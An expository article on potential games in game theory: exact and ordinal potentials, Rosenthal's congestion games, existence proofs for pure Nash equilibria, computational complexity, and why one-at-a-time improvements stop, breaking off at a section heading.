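# Pure Nash equilibria in potential games: why they exist, why improving play reaches them, and why they can still be hard to compute

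## What is a potential game, and what counts as finding an equilibrium?

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each player's result depends on what the others do. A potential game is one in which a single function of everyone's choices tracks what each player gains or loses by changing strategy alone. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can profitably depart alone. Many games have no Nash equilibrium unless the players randomise, but every potential game with finitely many strategies has one without randomisation, and players who keep making selfish improvements one at a time eventually reach one. Models of road traffic, data routing and competition between firms are often potential games.

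In 1973, the economist Robert Rosenthal described congestion games, in which players share resources whose cost depends on the number of users. He used a potential function to show that these games always have an equilibrium. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley extended the idea beyond congestion games into a general theory in *Potential Games*, which first circulated in 1988 and was published in 1996. Computer scientists later studied how much work it takes to compute an equilibrium, a question the existence proof leaves open.

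### Games, moves and equilibria

A finite game in strategic form has players $1, \dots, n$, a finite set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function $u_i$ for each player $i$. Each player chooses one strategy, once, without seeing the others' choices. The resulting combination $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ is called a profile, and player $i$ receives the payoff $u_i(s)$, where higher is better. We write $s_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone except player $i$, so the whole profile can also be written as $(s_i, s_{-i})$.

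Suppose player $i$ switches from $s_i$ to $s_i'$ while the other players keep their strategies. The switch is an improving move if it strictly raises player $i$'s payoff, meaning $u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) > u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$. It is a best response if no other switch would raise the payoff more. A player who earns 2 and could earn 3 or 5 by switching has two improving moves, but only the switch to 5 is a best response.

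A pure equilibrium is a profile at which no player has an improving move. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow lane, and each must pull to their own left or right. If they choose the same side, they pass and each gets 1; otherwise both get 0. "Both left" and "both right" are pure equilibria, while at "one left, one right" either driver gains by switching. A profile is still an equilibrium if a player could switch and get the same payoff, because only a strict gain counts as an improvement.

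Some games, such as matching pennies, have no pure equilibrium. *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games* (Schoenebeck and Vadhan, 2012) uses a version in which two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 if the coins match, player 2 gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. If both show heads, player 2 gains by switching to tails. Player 1 then gains by switching to tails too, after which player 2 switches back to heads and player 1 follows. This loop includes all four profiles, so one player can always gain by switching.

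The loop stops if players can use mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each of a player's strategies. A mixed equilibrium is a profile of mixed strategies in which no player can raise their expected payoff by deviating alone. If player 2 shows heads with probability $q$, player 1 expects $q$ from heads and $1 - q$ from tails, and so is willing to randomise only when $q = 1/2$. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so the only equilibrium has both players tossing a fair coin. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one mixed equilibrium. Every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one, with all of each player's probability on a single strategy, but matching pennies shows that a mixed equilibrium need not be pure. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, give the criticism of randomised strategies within game theory as one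 reason to ask which games have a pure equilibrium.

### Exact potentials and the Prisoner's Dilemma

A function $P$ that assigns a number to each profile is an exact potential if, for every player $i$, every pair of strategies $s_i, s_i'$ and every choice $s_{-i}$ by the others,

$$u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) - u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) = P(s_i', s_{-i}) - P(s_i, s_{-i}).$$

The left side is the mover's change in payoff. The right side uses the same function whichever player moves. In the drivers' game, the drivers always receive the same payoff, so that payoff is itself an exact potential. Such games are called identical-interest games.

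A game in which the players' interests conflict sharply can have an exact potential too. Monderer and Shapley's example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners each confess or stay silent. Each cell below gives player 1's payoff, player 2's payoff and then the potential.

| | Player 2 confesses | Player 2 stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 confesses | 1, 1; $P = 4$ | 9, 0; $P = 3$ |
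| Player 1 stays silent | 0, 9; $P = 3$ | 6, 6; $P = 0$ |

If both players are silent and player 1 switches to confessing, player 1's payoff rises by 3, from 6 to 9, and the potential also rises by 3, from 0 to 3. If player 2 then confesses too, player 2's payoff rises by 1, from 0 to 1, and the potential also rises by 1, from 3 to 4. The other two pairs of neighbouring cells work the same way by symmetry. "Both confess" has the highest potential and is the game's only pure equilibrium. A profile that maximises $P$ is always an equilibrium, because any improving move from it would raise $P$ above its maximum.

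How can players in conflict behave as if they shared one objective? Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, gives the decomposition that explains it. In a game with an exact potential, each payoff has the form

$$u_i(s) = P(s) + d_i(s_{-i}),$$

where the term $d_i$ depends only on what the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, player 1's payoff is $P - 3$ whenever player 2 confesses and $P + 6$ whenever player 2 stays silent. Player 1 cares a great deal about that difference of 9 but has no way of affecting it. Nearly all the conflict in the game sits in the part of the payoff that the player cannot control, and it therefore drops out of every comparison between the player's own strategies.

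The same slides give a test that does not require guessing $P$. A finite game has an exact potential if and only if the movers' gains and losses sum to zero around every loop of four moves in which two players alternate and end where they began. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the loop from "both silent" gives $3 + 1 - 1 - 3 = 0$. In matching pennies, the loop gives $1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4$, so no exact potential exists. An exact potential is unique up to an added constant, so 104, 103, 103 and 100 would work as well as 4, 3, 3 and 0 for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

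### Weaker kinds of potential

Exactness is a delicate property. Double player 2's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as if that player kept accounts in another currency. Nobody's incentives change, yet the loop sum becomes $3 + 2 - 1 - 6 = -2$, and the exact potential is gone. A weighted potential repairs this by giving each player a positive weight $w_i$:

$$u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) - u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) = w_i \left[ P(s_i', s_{-i}) - P(s_i, s_{-i}) \right].$$

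With weights 1 and 2, the old potential 4, 3, 3, 0 fits the altered game.

An ordinal potential drops the sizes of the gains and keeps only their direction:

$$u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) > u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \iff P(s_i', s_{-i}) > P(s_i, s_{-i}).$$

Yildiz illustrates the gap between ordinal and exact potentials with a slightly lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players get 5 if both stay silent. If only one confesses, the confessor gets 6 and the other gets 0. If both confess, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. Each player always gains by confessing, so the number of confessors is an ordinal potential. But the game has no exact potential, or even a weighted one. Player 1 gains 1 from confessing whatever player 2 does, so a weighted potential $P$ would have to rise by the same amount whether or not player 2 confesses. $P$ would then also have to rise by the same amount when player 2 confesses, whatever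 player 1 does, which would make player 2's gain the same in both cases. But player 2 gains 1 if player 1 stays silent and 2 if player 1 confesses.

An economic example shows where ordinal potentials come from in practice. In Cournot's model of oligopoly, firm $i$ chooses a quantity $q_i$, the price $\Pi(Q)$ depends on the total quantity $Q$, and each unit costs $c$ to make, so the firm's profit is $q_i(\Pi(Q) - c)$. Multiply that profit by the quantities of all the other firms and the result is the same expression for everyone:

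$$P(q_1, \dots, q_n) = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n \, (\Pi(Q) - c).$$

When firm $i$ changes its output, the other firms' outputs are fixed positive numbers, so $P$ rises exactly when firm $i$'s profit does. This model has an exact potential only if demand is linear, meaning that the price falls in a straight line as total output grows.

The weakest of the four notions is the generalised ordinal potential, which keeps the implication in one direction only:

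$$u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) > u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \implies P(s_i', s_{-i}) > P(s_i, s_{-i}).$$

Here $P$ must rise whenever the mover gains, but it may also rise when the mover is indifferent. The difference matters in games with ties, such as this one:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

From top-left, player 1 (who chooses the row) gains by moving to the bottom. Player 2 then gains by moving right, and player 1 gains by moving back to the top. Assigning the values 0, 1, 2, 3 to the four outcomes in this order gives a generalised ordinal potential. No ordinal potential exists, because it would have to rise strictly along this route but also be equal at top-left and top-right, where player 2 is indifferent.

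Every exact potential is a weighted potential with all weights equal to 1, every weighted potential is ordinal, and every ordinal potential is generalised ordinal. The examples above show that none of the converses holds. Terminology varies between sources. For instance, Hoefer's *Pure Nash Equilibria* uses "ordinal potential" for the one-way condition that Monderer and Shapley call generalised ordinal.

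### Congestion games, and which way the potential points

Rosenthal's congestion games remain the standard source of exact potentials. Such a game has a set of resources, and each strategy is a subset of them. Resource $r$ has a delay $d_r(k)$ that depends only on the number $k$ of players who use it, and not on who they are. If $n_r(s)$ players use resource $r$ in profile $s$, then player $i$ pays

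$$c_i(s) = \sum_{r \in s_i} d_r(n_r(s)).$$

Players in this setting want to make a cost small instead of making a payoff large. A cost is just a payoff with its sign reversed, $c_i = -u_i$, and the potential reverses with it. In a game with payoffs, improving moves raise the potential and equilibria sit at its high points. In a game with costs, improving moves lower the potential and one looks for its low points. Rosenthal's potential follows the cost convention:

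$$\Phi(s) = \sum_r \sum_{k=1}^{n_r(s)} d_r(k).$$

For each resource, the inner sum adds the delay with one user, the delay with two users, and so on up to the current number of users.

Fabrikant and colleagues describe a small network in which players A, B and C each travel from S to T. The delays are as follows.

| Road | 1 user | 2 users | 3 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to X | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| X to T | 2 | 3 | 6 |
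| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| S to Y | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Y to T | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Let A take the route S–X–Y–T, B take S–X–T and C take S–Y–T. Their costs are 9, 5 and 9, and the potential is $(2+3) + 2 + 1 + 4 + (1+5) = 18$. If C switches to S–X–T, its cost falls by 1 to $5 + 3 = 8$, and the potential also falls by 1, to $(2+3+5) + (2+3) + 1 + 0 + 1 = 17$. A's cost is now 7. If A then switches to S–Y–T, its cost falls by 2 to 5, and the potential also falls by 2, to 15. The costs are now 5 for A and 6 each for B and C. No player can lower their cost by switching alone, so the profile is a pure equilibrium.

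An improvement path is a sequence of profiles in which each step is an improving move by one player. A game has the finite improvement property if every improvement path is finite.

The potential measures progress toward equilibrium, not how well the players are doing. Fabrikant and colleagues remark that Rosenthal's function has no natural interpretation as social welfare. When C switched routes, C's cost fell by 1 and A's by 2, but the cost to B, who had not switched, rose by 3. The total cost stayed at 23 while the potential fell. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the potential is greatest where the prisoners' payoffs add up to 2 and least where they add up to 12.

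Congestion games are as general as games with exact potentials. Monderer and Shapley proved that every finite game with an exact potential can be rewritten as a congestion game, with resources and delays chosen so that each original strategy becomes a set of resources and every player's payoffs stay the same.

### Payoff tables and concise games

How hard it is to find a pure equilibrium depends on how the game is written down. The textbook method is a table that lists every player's payoff at every profile. Given such a table, an algorithm can easily find the pure equilibria by checking, at each profile, whether any player would gain by switching. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello, 2011) shows that this scan needs very little working memory, and it finds all the pure equilibria in any game, with or without a potential.

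A payoff table grows exponentially with the number of players. Schoenebeck and Vadhan count $n \cdot 2^n$ payoff values for $n$ players with two strategies each, so a game with thirty players has about a billion strategy profiles and needs a table of some 32 billion numbers. A congestion game with thirty players, two routes each and fifty roads needs only 1,500 delay values and a list of the roads on each of the sixty routes. Such a game is called concise, meaning that a short rule replaces the table and any particular payoff can be computed from it. Checking every profile for an equilibrium is still possible, but the time it takes is now far out of proportion to the length of the game's description. For this reason, Fabrikant and colleagues remark that the computational question is meaningful only when there are many players and the payoffs are implicit.

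Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require, makes "out of all proportion" precise. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its worst-case number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the length of its input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes polynomial time as the accepted standard of feasibility and exponential growth as the traditional mark of intractability. A computer that checks a billion profiles a second gets through the thirty-player game in about a second, but it would take some 36 years for sixty players and about 40 trillion years for a hundred. A method that took $n^3$ steps for $n$ players would need only a million steps for a hundred players.

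Input length is the number of symbols in the game's description. A number written in binary takes few digits even when it is huge. Sixty binary digits, for example, are enough to write a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. A congestion game with a short description can therefore have enormous delays, so an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of the delays, rather than with their number of digits, does not run in polynomial time.

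In this literature, "efficient" means fast to compute, whereas economists use the word for outcomes that serve the players well. An efficient algorithm may therefore return an outcome that is bad for the players, such as the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both prisoners confess.

For concise games without a potential, Gottlob and colleagues proved that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, even if each player's payoff depends on at most three other players. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" answer has a short certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them.

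The proof turns a logical formula into a game with one player for each variable and one for each clause, where each player chooses "true", "false" or a third option. If the variable players' choices satisfy every clause, all players can get the top payoff, and none gains by changing. If a clause is false, its player gains by taking the third option, and the player for a variable in that clause then gains by taking it too. The clause player then does better with "false", the variable player does better by returning to a truth value, and the cycle repeats as long as the formula remains unsatisfied. As in matching pennies, some player can always gain by switching, so a formula with no satisfying assignment yields a game with no pure equilibrium.

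A potential rules out endless cycles of improving moves, so every potential game has a pure equilibrium. The remaining problem is to find one. The input is a concise description of the game, and the output is a profile at which no player has an improving move. Any such profile will do, even if another has a better potential or treats the players better, or if actual play would have reached a different one. A proposed answer can usually be checked quickly by comparing each player's payoff with the payoff of every alternative strategy. In a network, where the number of possible routes can be exponential, a shortest-path calculation for each player replaces this comparison. For congestion games in general, Fabrikant and colleagues proved that finding a pure equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PLS, for polynomial local search.

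## Why does every finite potential game have a pure equilibrium?

Take a game with finitely many players, finitely many strategies for each, and an exact potential $P$. The existence proof has four steps.

1. The number of profiles is finite, because it is the product of the sizes of the players' strategy sets.
2. A finite collection of numbers has a largest member, so there is a profile $s^*$ with $P(s^*) \ge P(s)$ for every profile $s$.
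3. Suppose some player $i$ could gain by switching from $s_i^*$ to $t_i$ while the others stay put. The potential would rise by the amount of the gain, so $P(t_i, s_{-i}^*) > P(s^*)$.
4. This contradicts step 2. No player has an improving move from $s^*$, which is therefore a pure equilibrium.

Step 3 uses only the fact that the potential rises whenever the mover gains, not how much it rises, so the proof covers every finite game with a generalised ordinal potential.

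A finite potential game still has a pure equilibrium after some strategies are removed, as long as every player has at least one left. If a city closes some roads but leaves every driver at least one route, the old potential, restricted to the remaining profiles, is a potential for the new game, so that game also has a pure equilibrium. A game without a potential can lose its pure equilibrium this way. Suppose we add to matching pennies a third option that pays its user 2 whatever the other player does. Both players taking it is a pure equilibrium, but removing it leaves matching pennies, where improving moves loop forever. The larger game has no potential of any kind because it contains the same loop, and no function can rise at every step of a loop.

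### Equilibria that do not maximise the potential

Step 2 compares $s^*$ with every other profile, but an equilibrium only needs a potential at least as high as that of its neighbours, the profiles that differ from it in one player's strategy. With thirty players and two strategies each, a profile has thirty neighbours, out of about a billion profiles in all. Sandholm (2009) points out in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* that the pure equilibria of an exact potential game are precisely the local maximisers of the potential, where "local" refers to these one-player changes. The global maximisers are always among them, but there may be others.

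The stag hunt is a coordination game with such an extra equilibrium. Two hunters each choose to hunt either a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which either can catch alone. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, player 2's payoff and the potential.

| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hunts stag | 4, 4; $P = 1$ | 0, 3; $P = 0$ |
| Player 1 hunts hare | 3, 0; $P = 0$ | 3, 3; $P = 3$ |

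"Both stag" and "both hare" are pure equilibria, because a hunter who switches alone drops from 4 to 3 at "both stag" and from 3 to 0 at "both hare". Only "both hare" maximises the potential, although both hunters would be better off at "both stag". The potential ranks the two equilibria by how much a hunter would lose by switching alone, which is 3 at "both hare" and 1 at "both stag".

The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same mismatch with welfare, since mutual confession maximises the potential but not the total payoff. The mismatch follows from the decomposition $u_i(s) = P(s) + d_i(s_{-i})$. In a two-player game the payoffs add up to $2P + d_1 + d_2$, and the potential omits the last two terms. For the prisoners, these terms add 12 to the total when both stay silent and subtract 6 when both confess.

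With a generalised ordinal potential, every local maximiser is an equilibrium, which is all that existence needs. However, an equilibrium need not be a local maximiser. *Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games* (Voorneveld, 1996) illustrates this with a game in which every payoff is zero. Every profile is then an equilibrium, and any function is a generalised ordinal potential because no deviation ever raises a payoff. If the chosen function has only one local maximiser, all the other equilibria are not local maximisers.

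### Rosenthal's potential

For the proof to apply to congestion games, Rosenthal's function $\Phi$, which adds up each resource's delays at loads from one up to the current load, must be a potential for every one of them. The function looks arbitrary, because nobody in the game pays the delay that a resource would have had with fewer users. The proof that Fabrikant and colleagues give, which regroups the delays by player, makes sense of it. Imagine that the players arrive one at a time, in the order $1, \dots, n$, and that on arrival each pays a toll on every resource in their strategy. The toll on a resource is its delay given the number of users who have arrived so far, including the new one. The first user of resource $r$ pays $d_r(1)$, the second pays $d_r(2)$, and so on, so the resource collects exactly what it contributes to $\Phi$. Adding up by player instead of by resource gives

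$$\Phi(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{r \in s_i} d_r\big(n_r^{\le i}(s)\big),$$

where $n_r^{\le i}(s)$ is the number of players among $1, \dots, i$ who use $r$.

If the last player to arrive changes strategy, everyone else's tolls stay the same because they have already paid. The last player arrives when all the others are in place, so their toll is their true cost, $c_n(s)$ before the change and $c_n(s')$ after it. The total $\Phi$ therefore changes by $c_n(s') - c_n(s)$, the player's own change in cost. The order of arrival affects who pays which toll but not how much each resource collects, so any player can be placed last without altering $\Phi$, and the same calculation holds for every player. A profile that minimises $\Phi$ is then a pure equilibrium, by the four-step proof with the signs reversed.

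The three-player network of Fabrikant and colleagues illustrates how the tolls work. A starts on S–X–Y–T, B on S–X–T and C on S–Y–T. C then moves to S–X–T, and A moves to S–Y–T.

| Profile | Order of arrival | Tolls | $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C | 4, 5, 9 | 18 |
| After C's move | A, B, C | 4, 5, 8 | 17 |
| Same profile, A placed last | B, C, A | 4, 6, 7 | 17 |
| After A's move | B, C, A | 4, 6, 5 | 15 |

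The first two rows differ only in C's toll, which falls by 1, the amount C saves. The third row shows the same profile as the second with the players in a different order, and the tolls still total 17. Because A is now last, A's move lowers only the last toll, from 7 to 5.

Three players with three routes each make 27 profiles, few enough to check them all. The lowest value of $\Phi$ is 15, which occurs when two players take S–X–T and one takes S–Y–T. There are three such profiles, one for each choice of the player who goes by Y. In each of the other 24, some player has an improving move, so every equilibrium of this game minimises the potential globally, unlike in the stag hunt.

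The toll argument works whether delays rise or fall with use. For example, it applies to a subscription whose users split the cost, so that each pays less as more people join. But it does require each delay to depend only on the number of users, not on who they are. Suppose a car of weight 1 and a lorry of weight 2 share a road whose delay depends on total weight. The tolls add up to $d(1) + d(3)$ if the car arrives first and $d(2) + d(3)$ if the lorry does. Because the total depends on the order, the step that moves an arbitrary player to the end of the line fails.

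*Representation of Finite Games as Network Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2013) proves that every finite game is equivalent to a congestion game on a network if the players may have different weights. The same holds if they have equal weights but may have different cost functions. Matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium, is therefore equivalent to a weighted congestion game, so weighted congestion games are not guaranteed to have a pure equilibrium.

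### Recognising an exact potential game

Congestion games have a known potential function. For a game given only as a list of payoffs, we can use Monderer and Shapley's four-cycle test, under which an exact potential exists if and only if the movers' gains sum to zero around every four-move loop.

One direction is immediate. If $P$ exists, the movers' gains around a loop sum to zero, because each gain equals the change in $P$ and $P$ ends at its starting value.

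Conversely, suppose that every four-move loop sums to zero. We can then construct a potential $P$. Choose a starting profile $b$ and set $P(b) = 0$. For any other profile $s$, let the players switch from $b$ to $s$ one at a time, and define $P(s)$ as the sum of each mover's change in payoff. The order of the moves does not affect this sum, because swapping two consecutive moves changes it by the total around one four-move loop, which is zero, and repeated swaps turn any order into any other. To check that $P$ is an exact potential, compare $s$ with a profile in which only player $i$ plays differently, and use an order in which $i$ moves last. The two sums agree until the last move, so they differ by exactly the difference in $i$'s payoffs.

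An exact potential is unique up to a constant. If $P$ and $Q$ are both exact potentials, a change of strategy by one player changes both by the same amount, so $P - Q$ stays the same. Changing the players' strategies one at a time leads from any profile to any other, so $P - Q$ is the same everywhere. All exact potentials of a game therefore have the same global maximisers. Ordinal potentials are not unique in this way, and their maximisers can differ. In the stag hunt, the values 5 for "both stag", 3 for "both hare" and 0 for the other profiles also form an ordinal potential, which is maximised at "both stag", while the exact potential is maximised at "both hare".

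Sandholm's test works on whole payoff tables instead of loops. In a two-player game, subtract from each of player 1's payoffs the average of its row and the average of its column, then add back the average of the whole table. What remains is the part of the payoff that comes from the combination of the two strategies and not from either alone. Do the same for player 2. An exact potential exists if and only if the two remaining tables are identical. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1's payoffs of 1 and 9 from confessing and 0 and 6 from silence leave

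$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and player 2's payoffs leave the same table. In matching pennies, player 1's table has 0.5 where the coins match and −0.5 where they differ, and player 2's has the opposite signs, so the game fails the test. With ten strategies each, there are 2,025 four-move loops to go round but only 100 pairs of entries to compare.

The method also gives a potential. Averaged over the opponent's choices, either prisoner's payoff is 5 from confessing and 3 from silence, which is 1 above and 1 below the overall average of 4. Adding both players' deviations to the table above gives 1.5 where both confess, 0.5 where one does and −2.5 where neither does. These are the values 4, 3, 3 and 0 from before, each lowered by 2.5. For $n$ players, Sandholm splits the game into $2^n$ component games, one for each set of "active" players whose choices affect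 the payoffs in it. The game has an exact potential if and only if all the active players in each component have the same payoffs. The sum of those shared payoffs is then a potential.

There is also a closed formula for the difference in potential between any two profiles $x$ and $y$ of a finite exact potential game, which Milchtaich (2024), in *Potential in Population Games*, derived by letting the players randomise between the two:

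$$P(x) - P(y) = \int_0^1 \sum_{i=1}^n \big[ u_i(x_i, m_{-i}^p) - u_i(y_i, m_{-i}^p) \big] \, dp.$$

Here $m_{-i}^p$ means that each player other than $i$ independently plays their strategy in $x$ with probability $p$ and their strategy in $y$ otherwise, and $u_i$ is the expected payoff. For the prisoners, let $x$ be both confessing and $y$ be both staying silent. Each gains $3 - 2p$ by confessing when the other confesses with probability $p$. The two gains sum to $6 - 4p$, and the integral of this sum from 0 to 1 is 4, the difference between the potential's maximum and minimum values.

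### Every exact potential game is a congestion game

Monderer and Shapley proved the converse of Rosenthal's result, that every finite exact potential game is isomorphic to a congestion game, meaning that the two differ only in the names of the players and strategies. *Congestion Games and Potentials Reconsidered* (Voorneveld, Borm and colleagues, 1999) gives an easier proof. The decomposition $u_i = P + d_i$ suggests how to build the congestion game, with one kind of resource for $P$ and another for the $d_i$ terms.

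The first kind of resource reproduces $P$. There is one such resource for each profile $s$, and each strategy contains the resources of all the profiles in which it appears. When the players choose $s$, the resource for $s$ is the only one of these that all $n$ players use. Its cost is $-P(s)$ when all $n$ use it and zero otherwise, so each player receives a payoff of $P(s)$ from these resources.

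The second kind of resource reproduces $d_i$. For each player $i$ and each combination $s_{-i}$ of the others' strategies, there is a resource that player $i$ always uses and that each other player $j$ uses unless they play their strategy in $s_{-i}$. Player $i$ is therefore its only user exactly when the others play $s_{-i}$. Its cost is $-d_i(s_{-i})$ with one user and zero with more. The only resource of this kind that affects player $i$'s payoff is then the one for the strategies the others are playing, and it contributes $d_i(s_{-i})$.

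The Prisoner's Dilemma can be written as a congestion game with eight resources, where each strategy uses five. When both players confess, player 1 shares the "both confess" resource with player 2, at a cost of −4, and is alone on the "player 2 confesses" resource, at a cost of 3. The other three resources in player 1's strategy cost nothing. Player 1's total cost is therefore −1, which corresponds to the payoff of 1 in the original table.

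Milchtaich strengthened the theorem by turning such resources into roads. Roads that only one player can use connect the resources in each strategy into a continuous route, and all the players travel between the same two points. Every finite game with an exact potential is therefore a game of choosing routes through a network. However, the theorem gives no computational shortcut. With thirty players and two strategies each, the construction with profiles as resources needs about 17 billion resources, so it turns a game with a short description into a congestion game with an enormous one.

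*A universal construction generating potential games* (Kukushkin, 2016) describes a counterpart to congestion games in which each player has a fixed list of facilities and chooses only how to use them. All users of a facility receive the same payoff from it. Every exact potential game can be written in this form with only $n + 1$ facilities. One facility, shared by all the players, gives $P + d_1 + \dots + d_n$. For each player $j$, another facility, shared by everyone except $j$, gives $-d_j$. Player $i$ receives the first payoff and every $-d_j$ except their own, for a total of $P + d_i$. This argument doesn't depend on the number of strategies, so unlike the congestion theorem it also covers games with infinite strategy sets.

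### Infinite strategy sets

Many economic models let players choose any price or quantity. Step 2 of the existence proof then fails, because an infinite set of numbers need not have a largest member. In a one-player example of Voorneveld's, the player names an integer and receives that amount. The payoff is an exact potential, but no integer is the largest, so there is no equilibrium. In another, the player chooses a positive number $x$ and receives $-1/x$. The payoff rises toward 0 as $x$ grows but never reaches it, so again there is no equilibrium.

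The second failure is much milder than the first. If an exact potential is bounded above, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ some profile has a potential within $\varepsilon$ of the upper limit. No player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating from that profile, since a larger gain would raise the potential above the limit. The player who receives $-1/x$, for example, can get as close as they like to the upper limit of 0 by choosing a large $x$. This argument fails when the potential is unbounded. Voorneveld repeats an example by Norde and Tijs in which two players name positive integers $i$ and $j$, and receive $i - j$ and $j - i$. The sum $i + j$ is an exact potential, and from every profile either player can gain any amount by naming a large enough number.

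The potential is again guaranteed to have a maximum if the strategy sets are compact, which for sets of numbers means closed and bounded, and the potential is continuous, so that small changes in strategy cause only small changes in its value. A continuous function on a compact set attains a maximum, and the rest of the proof still holds. Kukushkin notes that upper semicontinuity can replace continuity. An upper semicontinuous function may jump, but its value at a point is never below the limit of its values along a sequence approaching that point. If those values approach the function's least upper bound, the function therefore reaches that bound at the point itself.

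These are conditions on the potential, but a modeller usually knows the payoffs. We can write an exact potential $P$ as a sum of payoff differences by switching players one at a time, so $P$ is continuous if every payoff is continuous in the whole profile. Every exact potential game with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs therefore has a pure equilibrium.

Compactness alone does not guarantee a pure equilibrium in an infinite potential game, as one of Kukushkin's examples shows. Two traders each choose a spot on a street that runs from 0 to 1, with the best trade at 0. A trader at $x$ earns $2 - x$ if alone there and $1 - x$ if the other is there too. This is a congestion game with infinitely many resources, and it has an exact potential. A trader who is not at 0 gains by moving a little closer to it. If both are at 0, each earns 1 and could earn nearly 2 by moving slightly away.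 The potential has no maximum because it approaches 4 as the traders approach 0 from different spots, but falls to 3 when both are at 0.

For ordinal potentials even continuous payoffs are not enough. Voorneveld proved this with a game in which two players choose $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, and receive

$$u_1 = \frac{x y^6}{(x^2 + y^2)^3}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{x^6 y}{(x^2 + y^2)^3},$$

with both payoffs equal to 0 at $(0, 0)$. The payoffs are continuous and the strategy sets compact. The function $P = xy/(x^2+y^2)^3$, again with the value 0 at $(0,0)$, is an ordinal potential, because $u_1 = y^5 P$ and $u_2 = x^5 P$. But at $x = y = 1/n$ it equals $n^4/8$, which grows without limit as the players approach $(0, 0)$. Voorneveld showed that every other ordinal potential for the game also lacks a maximum. The game does have a pure equilibrium, which is $(0,0)$ itself, since a player facing 0 receives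 0 whatever they do. There $P$ takes its lowest value, so in this game maximising the potential is the wrong way to look for the equilibrium.

Voorneveld also found that weaker assumptions are enough when all players but one have finite strategy sets. If the last player has a compact strategy set and a payoff that is upper semicontinuous in their own strategy, every such game with a generalised ordinal potential has a pure equilibrium. This follows from the finite case. The others' strategies form finitely many combinations, and the last player has a best response to each. Keeping one best response per combination and discarding the last player's other strategies leaves a finite game that still has a potential, so it has a pure equilibrium. That equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game, because the last player kept a best response to whatever the others are doing.

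### A maximiser without a method

The existence proof for finite games relies on the fact that a finite set of numbers has a largest member. The proof gives no method for finding that member, and a concise game has too many profiles to check one by one.

Finding the global maximiser can be much harder than the existence proof makes it seem. In the party affiliation game, which Fabrikant and colleagues discuss, each of $n$ people joins one of two parties, $s_i = 1$ or $s_i = -1$. An integer $w_{ij}$ measures how friendly $i$ and $j$ are, and is negative if they are enemies. Person $i$'s payoff is the sign of $\sum_j s_i s_j w_{ij}$, which is 1 if friends in the same party and enemies in the other outweigh enemies in the same party and friends in the other. When person $i$ changes party, this sum changes sign and the terms for all other pairs stay the same. The total of $s_i s_j w_{ij}$ over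 all pairs therefore rises exactly when the mover gains, so it is an ordinal potential.

If everyone is an enemy of everyone else to some degree, maximising the potential means dividing the group into two parties so that the total enmity between them is as large as possible. This is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Fifty people can be divided in about a quadrillion ways, and no known method is guaranteed to find the best division in polynomial time. In some other potential games, a global optimum is easy to compute. For example, when all the travellers in a network share one origin and one destination, a standard minimum-cost flow calculation minimises Rosenthal's potential.

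A division in the party game is an equilibrium if no single person wants to change sides, even if it is not the best division. Checking this takes only fifty comparisons. If someone would gain by moving, that move raises the potential. Repeating the check after each such move is the obvious way to search for an equilibrium, and it doesn't require knowing which division maximizes the potential.

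## Why do one-at-a-time improvements always stop?

Players in a finite potential game can start at any profile and revise their choices one at a time. As long as some player can gain by switching, one such player switches. Each switch raises the potential, so play never returns to an earlier profile. There are finitely many profiles, so the switching must end, and it can end only at a profile where no player can gain by switching, which is a pure equilibrium.

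Monderer and Shapley called this the finite improvement property. It gives a second proof that a pure equilibrium exists and, unlike the argument from the maximum, a procedure for reaching one. Players don't need to know the potential, or even that the game has one. They only need to recognise when a switch would raise their own payoff. They can move in any order, and a player with several improving moves can choose any of them. As in the earlier existence proof, a generalised ordinal potential is enough. The proof bounds the number of moves only by the number of profiles, which is enormous in a concise game.

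The order of moves can decide which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose that in the stag hunt one hunter goes for the stag and the other for a hare. If the hare hunter moves first, they switch to the stag and gain 1, and play stops at "both stag". If the stag hunter moves first, they switch to hares and gain 3, and play stops at "both hare".

### Only games with a potential have the property

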